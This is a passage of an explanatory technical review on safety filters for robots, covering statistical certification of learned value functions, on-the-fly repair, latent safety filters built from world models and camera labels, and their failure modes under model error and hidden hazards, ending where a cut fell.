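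*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses this idea to correct DeepReach. The method finds the highest learned value among the sampled states that failed and counts only states above that value as safe. If one failing state has a learned value of 0.3, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.3 everywhere, so a single outlier can remove much of the safe set.

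Their later method tolerates failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, choose ε so that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if exactly a share ε of the set is bad. With k = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. This is an application of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with a condition on random samples.

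For the three cars, accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% enlarged the certified region by about 45%. An engineer who tries several thresholds on the same samples has to account for the added chance that one passes by luck. With β at 10⁻¹⁶, the total probability of error is still at most 10⁻¹³ after a thousand attempts.

*Conformal prediction*, a method from machine learning, ranks the outcome of a new case among the outcomes of earlier ones. If k of N sampled runs failed, the next random state is safe with a probability of at least (N − k)/(N + 1). After 99 runs without a failure, that is 99%. This figure is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. The full distribution of the share of states that are safe gives a bound that holds with a chosen confidence for the sample actually drawn. Lin and Bansal show that this bound is identical to the one from scenario optimisation.

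The test can also show that a network is useless as a certificate. Feng and colleagues applied it to their quadcopter with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, where 2,292 runs without a failure are enough. They could certify 3.65% of all states for their own method and none for the other two.

The simulated runs can also improve V. Lin and Bansal retrained their networks on the outcomes, weighting unsafe states mislabeled as safe a thousand times more heavily than safe states mislabeled as unsafe. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the original network had no region that met a 99.99% standard. After retraining, the certified region had a volume of 0.19. The region for the three cars grew by only 2.3%, probably because their network was already good.

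### What such a bound covers

The bound covers only false safes, so a network that labels almost every state unsafe can pass easily. It also applies to a set as a whole, not to any particular state. False safes may cluster, for example where a third car is between two others. If they make up 10⁻⁵ of the set but a task reaches them a thousand times more often than random sampling does, one start in a hundred is a false safe.

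A safety filter makes this more likely, because the safety policy usually takes over near the boundary, where a small error in V can change its sign. Sampling evenly from the whole set includes many easy states far from the boundary. The theorem allows any sampling distribution, so an engineer could sample only from a thin layer along the boundary, or from states where the filter intervened in earlier runs. The bound would then apply more directly to the states that matter.

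The largest gap is that the simulations use the same dynamics model f as the analysis, so they cannot reveal an error in it. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared in the model, but at only 4 on the real road. At 20 metres per second, V is positive at every distance over 40 metres. All 3,684,118 simulated cars stop in time because they brake at the model's rate. On the real road, every car that starts between 40 and 50 metres from the wall hits it. More samples would reduce ε but would not correct the model. The same applies to a learned world model, whose errors reappear in every simulated run.

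Disturbances are a related problem, because a simulated run tests only the ones that occur in it. Lin and Bansal simulate systems without disturbances and leave the worst case to future work.

### Repairing V during operation

If a learned V is wrong in only a few places, recomputing all of it is wasteful. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct an approximate V on a grid while the robot operates.

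The local method, HJ-Patch, starts with a list of the grid points near the boundary of the supposed safe set. At each point, it checks whether some action can keep V from falling under the worst disturbance. If none can, it lowers V there and adds the neighbouring points to the list. Otherwise it removes the point from the list. The repair is complete when the list is empty.

Suppose a system has only one possible trajectory, which ends in failure, and a network assigns the trajectory's first four states the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. The second state is wrongly labeled safe, since its only successor has the value −1. The first round lowers the second state to −1. The first state's only successor now has the value −1, so the second round lowers the first state too. The other two states need no change.

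HJ-Patch never raises a value, so no round can create a new false safe in an unchanged environment, but the method also cannot correct false unsafes. If the process converges, the remaining set is the largest part of the original set in which the robot can stay, up to the accuracy of the grid. A second method from Tonkens and colleagues, RefineCBF, updates the whole grid and can also raise values. A cautious variant first shrinks the set until it is safe and only then lets it grow.

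In simulation, a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove. With HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, it avoided them in nine of ten runs, and a communication delay may explain the one collision. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough, and recomputing V from scratch was too slow. A solver as fast as Weekly and Bayen's might make recomputing V practical, if its speed carries over to this robot.

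In the physical trials of RefineCBF, a quadcopter avoided an obstacle that had been hidden behind another one in all ten flights, and the updated V settled in under two seconds. In another trial, a fan blew across a narrow passage, and the quadcopter got through in nine of ten flights. When the same method received no information about the changes, the quadcopter crashed every time. This shows that V must reflect the current surroundings, but the trials didn't compare RefineCBF with other ways of updating V.

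The test conditions were also favourable. Motion capture supplied the quadcopter's position, the researchers simulated its obstacle and wind sensors, and they had measured the fan's effect beforehand. The method does not guarantee safety at the moment conditions change, because a new obstacle can appear so close that the robot is already in the unsafe set. The repair also takes place on a grid, so Tonkens and colleagues have used it during operation only for systems with up to four dimensions, and most systems that need a neural network have more.

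## How can a failure that nobody can write down become a failure set?

The methods for large systems still need a computable margin function, and so do some methods that work from images. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, learned V from a simulated racing car's camera, but during training they used the car's distance to the edge of the road as the margin. Nobody can measure such a distance for a bag of sweets that is about to spill.

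The *latent safety filter*, which Nakamura and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2025, takes its margin from labelled images instead. Its state and dynamics are also learned. Its equation for V is almost the same as the discounted safety equation of 2019.

| Ingredient | Classical analysis | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| State | Coordinates chosen by an engineer | A vector computed from camera images |
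| Dynamics | Equations or a simulator | A network trained on recorded images and actions |
| Failure set | An inequality on the coordinates | A classifier trained on labelled images |
| Value function | A grid, or a network trained on the equation | Reinforcement learning inside the learned dynamics |

### A state learned from camera images

A *world model* provides the items in the first two rows of the table. It has two parts. An encoder turns the robot's observations into a latent state z, a vector of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a.

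The training data are recordings of what the robot saw and did. At each recorded step, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, the encoder computes the latent state from the image that followed, and training reduces the difference between the two. On its own, this objective has a useless solution, because an encoder that turned every image into the same vector would make prediction trivial. A world model therefore needs another way to keep information in the latent state. Some models also learn to reconstruct the image from z, while others use an encoder already trained on a different task and leave it unchanged.

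Nakamura and colleagues used one model of each kind. They chose a recurrent state-space model for the simulations. Its encoder receives the previous latent state along with the new image. This gives the latent state a memory, which is necessary because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. They chose DINO-WM for the real robot. It builds on DINOv2, an image network that Meta had already trained on a very large collection of pictures. DINO-WM's latent state consists of the features DINOv2 computes for small patches of the image.

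The robot arm has two cameras, one on its wrist and one facing the scene. Two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels contain 98,304 numbers, while a typical latent state might have 512. Even 512 dimensions are far too many for a grid, so computing V requires reinforcement learning.

### From yes-or-no labels to a margin

People label each recorded image as showing a failure or not. They don't have to estimate how close the robot is to failing. They also don't have to recognise when a spill becomes certain, which would require predicting how the sweets will slide.

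The failure classifier ℓ takes a latent state and outputs a number. Training minimises a *hinge loss*:

L = average over safe images of max{ 0, δ − ℓ(z) } + average over failed images of max{ 0, δ + ℓ(z) }.

Suppose the constant δ, a small positive number, is 0.5. A safe image with an output of 0.8 adds nothing to the loss, because the output is already above 0.5. A safe image with an output of 0.2 adds 0.3, and one with an output of −0.4 adds 0.9. For failed images, the output should be −0.5 or lower, so an output of −0.8 adds nothing and an output of 0.1 adds 0.6.

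A classifier that always outputs zero separates nothing, but without δ its loss would be zero. Setting δ = 0.5 raises that loss to 1. The two separate averages also matter because failures are usually rare in recordings. If 5% of the images show a failure, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is wrong only on those images, but its loss is also 1 because the failed images are averaged separately.

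The trained classifier serves as the margin function ℓ, and the failure set is the set of latent states where ℓ is negative. The loss penalizes only values of ℓ that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. This is enough in the undiscounted theory, because the unsafe set depends only on the sign of ℓ.

This approach works only if the latent state keeps the information the label depends on, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes as a central assumption. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if two situations have the same latent state, a filter that reads only that state and the proposed action cannot treat them differently. They also compare three places where the labels can enter: a classifier on top of a finished world model, the training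 of the world model itself, and a separate encoder beside it. In their simulated navigation task, the filter with the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions.

### Solving the equation inside the model

With z in place of the true state, the safety equation becomes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where E is the average over the next latent states that the dynamics model considers possible. For learning, Nakamura and colleagues use the discounted form:

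V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

The average replaces the opponent, so a positive V is a weaker sign of safety. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 in nine of ten predicted futures and to one with V = −1 in the tenth. The average is 0.8, so the action counts as safe. Against an opponent who picks the worst future, its value would be −1. Averaging can therefore hide a rare failure, much as an expected reward can.

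Training takes place entirely in the model's predictions. It starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from a recorded image. The safety policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the classifier supplies the margin. A further network, the critic, learns Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a now and following the safety policy afterwards. The target for each predicted step is

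(1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), Q(z′, a′) },

where a′ is the safety policy's next action. At the same time, the safety policy learns to choose actions with a high Q. The real robot stays still during all of this, so no further sweets end up on the table. Nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a bag that is starting to tip, either. If a rescue exists in the model, training can find it.

When the robot runs, the encoder computes z from the current images. The filter then predicts where the task policy's action would lead. If V there is above a chosen threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the safety policy's action.

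### A car for which the right answer is known

In the first experiment, the failure was easy to write down. A simulated car had to avoid a fixed obstacle, and its position and heading described the state completely. Nakamura and colleagues chose this case because they could solve it exactly on a grid, which gave them a correct answer for every state. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving.

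Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with one that used the same kind of reinforcement learning on the privileged state, the car's true position and heading. They scored how well each filter separated safe from unsafe states using F1, which equals 1 when there are no errors and falls when unsafe states are labelled safe or safe states are labelled unsafe. In their paper, the filter that worked from images scored 0.984 and the one with the privileged state scored 0.987. Their project page lists 0.982 for the image-based filter. An F1 of 0.982 corresponds to about 3.7 errors for every 100 correct detections, 0.984 to about 3.3 and 0.987 to about 2.6.

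The safety policy that learned from images kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, and the policy with the privileged state did so from 246.

So working from images added very little error here, and most of the remaining error probably comes from the reinforcement learning that both methods share. But the conditions were favourable, since three numbers describe everything that matters, the obstacle never moves, and 2,000 random drives can cover most of what the car could do. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known answer, but not how well it does when there is no formula to compare it with.

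### Blocks that must not fall

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to pick up a green block without knocking over nearby red blocks. The dynamics now involve contact, and a red block may slide, tip or fall depending on how the arm pushes it.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with two alternatives. One was an unfiltered task policy that received a negative reward for violations. They trained it with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses a world model. The other was SQRL, which learns a *risk critic*, a network that estimates how likely the robot is to fail. They ran SQRL with two thresholds for acceptable risk. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

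| Method | Trials with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 18 | 36% |
| Risk critic, looser threshold | 14 | 28% |
| Risk critic, stricter threshold | 11 | 22% |
| Latent safety filter | 10 | 20% |

The filter and the critic with the stricter threshold differ by only one trial on safety, which is not meaningful in a sample this small. But the robot left 70% of its tasks unfinished with the stricter threshold, while the filter still let it do its work. Even the gap between the filter and the penalised policy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap of eight or more violations would appear in about one comparison in eight if the two were equally safe.

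A violation rate of 20% is also high for a safety mechanism. Nakamura and colleagues found that the filter sometimes allowed an unsafe action, and they believe the world model had mispredicted the action's consequences.

In one recorded fall, the safety value turned negative at step 14, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the block had visibly fallen. Both relied on the same labels, and nobody had labelled any image between those steps as dangerous. Backward reasoning gave 14 extra steps of warning because, in the dynamics model, every available action from step 14 led to an image that looked like a failure.

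### Why the risk critic behaves differently

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced SQRL in *Learning to be Safe* to keep robots safe while they learn a new task. Like the latent filter, it needs no formula for failure, only a signal that indicates whether the robot has failed. In one of their simulations, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it.

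For a state that is not yet a failure, the critic learns the risk

R(s, a) = γ E[R(s′, a′)],

and R is 1 once the robot has failed. The next action a′ comes from the policy in training, so R is the discounted probability that this policy will fail. SQRL rules out actions whose risk exceeds the threshold.

The risk critic's equation follows from the discounted safety equation if the failure classifier outputs exactly +1 for every safe state and −1 for every failed one. V can then never exceed 1, so in a safe state the minimum over time drops out and the safety equation reduces to V = 1 − γ + γE[V(z′)]. Substituting V = 1 − 2R gives the risk critic's equation, R = γE[R(z′)]. If both methods assume the same future actions, they learn the same function on a different scale, and V is negative exactly when R is above one half.

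However, V and R are based on different future actions. V describes what happens if the robot does its best to avoid failure from the next step on, while R describes what happens if it continues with a policy that also pursues the task. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its task policy always coasts. Full braking for one second leads to a state where V is 10, so the filter accepts it. The risk critic's estimate is based on the car coasting after that second and hitting the wall. Without discounting, the critic therefore gives braking a risk of 1, the same as coasting, even though the car can still avoid the wall after a second of braking but not after a second of coasting.

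Srinivasan and colleagues recognised this problem, so they train the critic on a policy that the critic already restricts, which means the predicted future contains fewer reckless actions. This helps, but the estimate is still for a robot that is working on its task. Such a robot always runs some risk of touching a red block when it is close to the blocks, so a strict threshold can keep it from approaching at all. A filter based on V allows the approach as long as the arm could still pull back.

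When no action falls below the risk threshold, SQRL takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode. Similar behavior may explain the unfinished block tasks.

The threshold also determines both how early it catches a failure and how much immediate risk it allows, and these two requirements can conflict. A failure that is certain to happen in n steps has a risk of γⁿ. Chen and colleagues report in their racing paper that the original work used a γ of 0.7. A failure that is certain to happen in five steps then has a risk of 0.17, the same as a 17% chance of failing immediately. A threshold of 0.2 catches inevitable failures up to four steps ahead, and a threshold of 0.05 catches them up to eight steps ahead. A designer who wants an earlier warning must therefore accept less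 immediate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues say that both γ and the threshold depend on the task and the environment, and they tune them in a setting where failures do no harm.

An adjustable threshold can also be useful. In another of their simulations, the robot could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route, while random noise disturbed its movements. It took the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and the longer route with a threshold of 0.05. Reachability analysis against an opponent doesn't allow this choice, because it counts any route as unsafe if the worst noise would lead the robot into the lava.

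Chen and colleagues compared the two learning rules on two small systems with known answers. One was a point on a line that had to stay within limits, and the other was a car with constant speed that had to reach a circle. Both rules learned from the same random actions and used the optimal controller for the next action. The Hamilton-Jacobi rule ranked states almost perfectly on both systems. The SQRL rule did reasonably well on the point but not on the car, and its results depended heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe.

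Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison favoured the Hamilton-Jacobi rule, which received a distance at every step while SQRL received only a yes or a no. This probably explains much of the difference, at least for the point on a line. With the optimal controller supplying the next action in both rules, margins of ±1 and the same γ, the two would have had the same exact solution. The latent filter doesn't have this advantage, because its margin also comes from yes-or-no labels. Its better results on the blocks therefore more likely come from the assumption that the robot will try to avoid failure.

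### A bag of sweets on a real robot

In the third experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories. The arm moved at random in about 80% of them, and the rest were demonstrations, half done carefully and half done badly on purpose to cause a spill. People labelled the images by hand in about two and a half hours, or about seven seconds per trajectory. That pace is plausible because spilled sweets stay on the table, so once someone marks the moment of the spill, every later image can be labelled a failure.

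The filter does not depend on the source of the proposed actions. The researchers tried it with policies trained to imitate demonstrations and with a person steering the arm remotely. In one run with a person in control, the filter let the arm grasp the bag, slowed a slide across the table and stopped an unsafe lift.

One task policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Nakamura and colleagues report these rates as 73.4% and 26.4%, but the counts give 73.3% and 26.7%. This drop in spills is better evidence than the comparison with the penalised policy in the block experiment, despite the smaller sample. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than 3% of the time.

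The researchers also tested the filter on a more careful policy, and it did not interfere. This result matters because a filter that froze the arm would also prevent spills. The filter had evidently learned to distinguish dangerous ways of lifting the bag from safe ones.

The remaining spills were mostly small. The cameras can't see where the sweets lie inside the bag, so the robot can't know exactly how far it can tip the bag without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues report that one or two sweets occasionally fell out. A worse failure occurred when the open end of the bag was out of view of both cameras, because a bag that is about to spill may then look the same as one that is not.

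Without retraining, the filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with different backgrounds. The researchers suspect this is because DINOv2's training on varied pictures may have made its features insensitive to such changes. The filter failed on two kinds of M&Ms, which differ from Skittles in how they move as well as in how they look. The recordings contained nothing from which the dynamics model could have learned how M&Ms move, and DINOv2's training on millions of photographs gave it no information about how a bag's contents slide.

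### When preventing the spill also prevents the lift

A count of spills doesn't show whether the robot picked up the bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined this. Its task policy tended to grasp the bag in a way that led to a spill. The original filter, which switches to the safety policy near the boundary, prevented the spill but also stopped the lift. With this filter, the robot completed the task safely in 38% of attempts.

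The obvious remedy is a filter in the style of control barrier functions, which picks the allowed action closest to the one the task policy proposed. In the latent version, an action is allowed if its safety value is at least a fixed fraction of the best available value, with a small correction for learning errors. The filter can nudge the arm towards a better grasp early, when a small change is enough.

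This needs a value function that shows which actions are slightly worse than others, and a classifier's output provides little of that information. The output is nearly constant on the safe side, drops steeply at the edge of the failure set and is nearly constant again beyond it. The value function learned from it tends to have the same shape. Suppose every action now scores between 0.94 and 0.95, and two steps later every action scores below zero. The filter would not intervene until it was too late for a small correction.

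The follow-up paper includes a theorem about this. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the steepest slopes of the margin and of the value function, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

A gentle margin therefore guarantees a value function whose slope is limited. The theorem doesn't prove that a steep margin must produce a steep value function. The evidence for that is a computed example with a simple car. All the sampled actions had similarly high values under a classifier's margin, but about half of them were rated less safe under a smooth margin.

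To obtain a smooth margin, the researchers add a penalty on steep slopes to the classifier's training but keep the same yes-or-no labels. They also change the critic's training data. In the original method, the critic is trained mostly on the safety policy's own actions. A cautious policy may never grasp the bag, in which case the critic's estimates for grasping or dragging it are little more than guesses, even though a filter has to evaluate these actions. The new method mixes in actions from the task policy.

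With both changes, safe completion on the real robot rose from 38% to 80%, and interventions in simulation were 45% smoother. The second change makes the filter less general, because training now uses the particular task policy that the filter will later guard. The original filter could be trained without that policy, though its critic may have been unreliable for exactly the actions the policy tended to choose.

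### What people supply in place of a formula

In the bag experiment, people supplied labels and recordings instead of writing an inequality for "spilled" or choosing a penalty for each spilled sweet. The recordings had to include failures, because a classifier cannot learn what a spill looks like from careful demonstrations alone, and a dynamics model trained without data on falling sweets has little basis for predicting a fall.

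Examples of failure are easy to collect with sweets, since someone can tip the bag over and sweep up afterwards. They are much harder to collect when nobody may cause the failure on purpose, as with an injury. Srinivasan and colleagues, whose critic also has to learn from failures, suggest collecting them in simulation, with the robot moving slowly, with a person present, or from records of past accidents. Each of these sources differs somewhat from the robot's later working conditions, and even a fairly small difference can matter, as it did with the M&Ms. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) is a later attempt to handle such unfamiliar situations.

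The labels also fix the definition of failure at training time. If someone later decided that a crumpled bag is also a failure, they would have to label images again, train a new classifier and repeat the reinforcement learning. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this limitation.

Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal assurance for the filter and say it does not ensure safety in all cases because of the learned world model and the approximate value function. The proof that a safety filter works does not apply here because the value function, dynamics, margin and state are all approximations.

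## What goes wrong when the failure set and the dynamics are learned?

A latent safety filter computes V inside a learned world model, so errors in the model cause errors in the safety assessment. Later work has traced the filter's failures to four faults, each with its own remedy.

### Safe outcomes that the model invents

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, demonstrates the first fault with a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. No training recording shows the car inside the rectangle. When the world model predicts a drive into it, the predicted car disappears from the rectangle and reappears in a safe spot. A world model has to output some next state for every action, and in unfamiliar situations it tends to output one that resembles its training data. The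 failure classifier then receives an ordinary safe state, so V is too high for the rectangle and for the states that lead into it.

Detecting this error requires checking whether the combination of latent state and action is familiar, because the invented state itself looks ordinary. Seo and colleagues train a group of extra networks, ten for the car and five for a robot arm, to predict the next latent state from z and a. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data, but can differ where there is none.

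Each network predicts a bell curve over the possible next states, not a single state. A wide curve can simply mean that the outcome is random, and more data would not make it narrower. The researchers want to measure only the uncertainty that comes from missing data, so they use the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve).

Here H is the entropy H(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, which grows as the distribution p spreads out and has an exact formula for bell curves. Suppose two networks each predict one coordinate of position. If both predict 1 with a standard deviation of 5, the average curve is the same as each single curve, so u is 0 even though both predictions are very uncertain. If one predicts 0 and the other 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, u is 0.38. As the two predictions move further apart, u approaches ln 2, or about 0.69.

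A step counts as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The rest of the reachability analysis stays the same, so V also becomes negative in states from which the robot can no longer avoid entering unfamiliar territory.

The value of ε comes from recordings kept out of training. For a robot that plays Jenga, there were 30. Each recording has a level that u stays below in 90% of its steps, and ε is the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. Conformal prediction guarantees that, with a probability of at least 90%, a new recording of the same kind will stay within ε in at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit the number of unfamiliar steps that go undetected, because there are no labelled examples of those.

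In one test with a simulated car, the recordings contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold ε, the filter classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe. When the researchers loosened the threshold slightly, raising ε by 0.3, this rose to 56%.

A second test used recordings of 1,000 expert drives that never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random drives. With 50 random drives, the original latent filter judged 30% of the unsafe states safe, and the new one 5%. With no random drives, the original filter did no better than guessing, while the new one had an average accuracy of 84% across safe and unsafe states. With 500 or more random drives, both reached 97%. The uncertainty measure thus helps when examples of failure are missing, but adds nothing once the recordings cover them well.

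The safety policies differed less. Across the roughly 10,000 recoverable starting states, both kept the car safe in 97% to 98% of runs. The benefit appeared in 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, where the safe share rose from 63% to 82%. The test also relied on knowing the car's true position. The car could safely leave the field, but the model had no data from outside it, so the researchers used the true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A filter with only images would probably have treated this escape route as a failure.

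The next task was to pull the middle block out of a simulated stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. The third row uses a simpler measure that doesn't separate randomness from missing data.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |
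| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The simpler measure prevented slightly more failures, but mostly by keeping the task from being completed. In a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, the original filter reduced the failure rate only from 52% to 49%, while the new filter reduced it to 22%.

The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the real Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with the original filter and in 8% with the new one, even though the original filter had a stricter intervention threshold. But a replay can't show whether the robot would have finished its task, and the blocks were always arranged as in training.

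Seo and colleagues also make the robot halt and ask for help if even the safety policy's action has an uncertainty above ε. In the Jenga trials, a block of a different colour did not trigger a halt, but a drastically different image did. Halting suits a robot arm beside a tower of blocks better than a car on a motorway, where stopping may cause a crash.

### A model that is wrong without being uncertain

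The networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026) show this in *When World Models Lie* with a car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training recordings. The networks all learned from the same recordings, none of which included the patch, so they make similar wrong predictions. Their disagreement is no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and it stays below the threshold until the car hits an obstacle.

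Another filter, ACoFi, fails for a related reason. According to Cao and Bansal, it compares the learned safety value with the value that the one-step equation gives for the same action. Both values come from the same wrong model, so they can match even when both are wrong for the actual road.

The error becomes measurable one step later, when the next image arrives. Cao and Bansal compute the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers with the help of the new image:

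e = ‖z − ẑ‖.

They use recent errors to choose a radius q, then replace the value of the predicted next state with the lowest value of V within that radius. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.6, the filter intervenes at 0.15, and V falls by 1 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.2, the lowest value is 0.4, so the task policy continues. If the car begins to slip and the radius grows to 0.5, the lowest value drops to 0.1, so the safety policy takes over.

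A method called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. It keeps a number α_t, and the radius is large enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of the errors so far. After each step,

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. In the experiments with robot arms, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. A miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, which enlarges the next radius, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Four good steps cancel one miss, so over a long run about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed upper limit, calibrated on earlier recordings, stops the search from straying into latent states that correspond to nothing real. At the start of a run, before there are any errors to go on, the filter uses this upper limit as its radius.

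Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is weak at the lengths of real runs. With their hardware settings, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 75%. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that allows misses in up to 56% of the steps. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration recordings, and a slippery patch can easily violate this assumption. Because the bound covers prediction errors rather than failures, the misses may fall on the steps that matter most. Cao and Bansal claim no formal safety guarantee.

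The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In one simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary model errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. In further tests with a different model time step or delayed camera images, it had the highest success rate. The uncertainty-aware filter had fewer failures in those tests but often left the task unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and called the safety policy until the arm stalled. The adaptive filter returned control once V had recovered.

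Both changes suit the adaptive filter well because they create a mismatch between predictions and images, which the filter measures. A hardware test, in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, included a more physical change. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings for each method under each of three conditions. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan unusually hard, both the adaptive and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented many failures, while the original filter and ACoFi prevented few. When they delayed the images by ten steps, the best of the other methods prevented half as many failures as the adaptive filter.

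The search for the lowest value takes time. The adaptive filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step and the others about 18, but all of them fit within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second. A more basic limit is that the filter can react only to errors it has already observed. If the first unexpected error makes failure unavoidable, increasing the radius at the next step cannot prevent it.

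### A hazard that the camera cannot see

A new image can correct the model only if it shows the relevant quantities. In classical control, an engineer lists temperature as a state variable, so a filter can track how uncertain the temperature is even without a thermometer. A world model learns its state from recordings. If they don't show temperature, the latent state may not represent it at all, in which case the model can't track that uncertainty. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Matthew Kim, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, calls this an "unknown unknown".

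Their clearest example is a simulated vehicle that starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. An ordinary camera image shows scorching only once the vehicle has left the plate, so a filter trained on ordinary images makes the vehicle stop and stay on the plate, where it overheats without ever looking burnt. This is the right solution given what the classifier can detect, because the predicted futures show a visible failure only when the vehicle leaves. A filter trained with an added infrared camera, which shows heat directly, makes the vehicle accelerate off the plate.

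Kim and colleagues found much the same with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. Failure meant a temperature above 72 °C, and an infrared camera supplied the labels. The task policy left the pan where it was. With both the infrared camera and an ordinary one, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed to do so in 17 of 20. The filter did intervene in those 17 trials, but its safety policy had not learned that lifting the pan helps. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat even while the arm was lifting it.

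A standard accuracy score understates this problem when most images are safe. The researchers therefore estimate what share of the uncertainty about the label an image removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y),

where Y is the safe-or-unsafe label, X the image, H(Y) the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and I(Y; X) the amount by which the image reduces it. For the wax, ordinary images scored at least 0.22 and infrared images at least 0.80. The corresponding accuracies were 87% and 97%, which look much closer together.

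The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training, when the world model receives ordinary images but must reconstruct the infrared ones as well. This adds no information to an ordinary image, and the score stayed low, at 0.15. But the F1 of the model's predictions rose from 0.90 to 0.94, and the safety policy now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its timing was less precise than with a working infrared camera, and it usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the wax, though it still had no way to measure the wax's temperature.

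In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill only after it happened. The filter for this task predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions, rather than learning a V, and held the arm still if the estimated probability of a spill was too high. With images alone, the model estimated a probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When the model also used data from a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened in only one of 50 trials.

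Here the researchers recalibrated the threshold without changing the model. They used 50 recorded spills and aimed to let through no more than 12% of future ones. The resulting threshold was 2% for the camera alone and 24% with the touch sensor. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill in 7 of 50. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed the motion in 18% of trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%. Calibration can therefore restore a chosen level of safety, but a robot that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones has to treat most empty ones as full.

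Both remedies require knowing what the camera misses. The first needs a sensor that shows the hidden quantity during training, and the second needs a set of real failures for calibration. The researchers acknowledge that such gaps are harder to find outside controlled experiments.

### The right sign but the wrong slope

A filter that switches between two policies needs only the sign of V, while one based on a control barrier function also needs a meaningful slope to compare actions.

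For a controller that acts in steps, a function B is a control barrier function if it is never positive inside the failure set and if in every state some action satisfies

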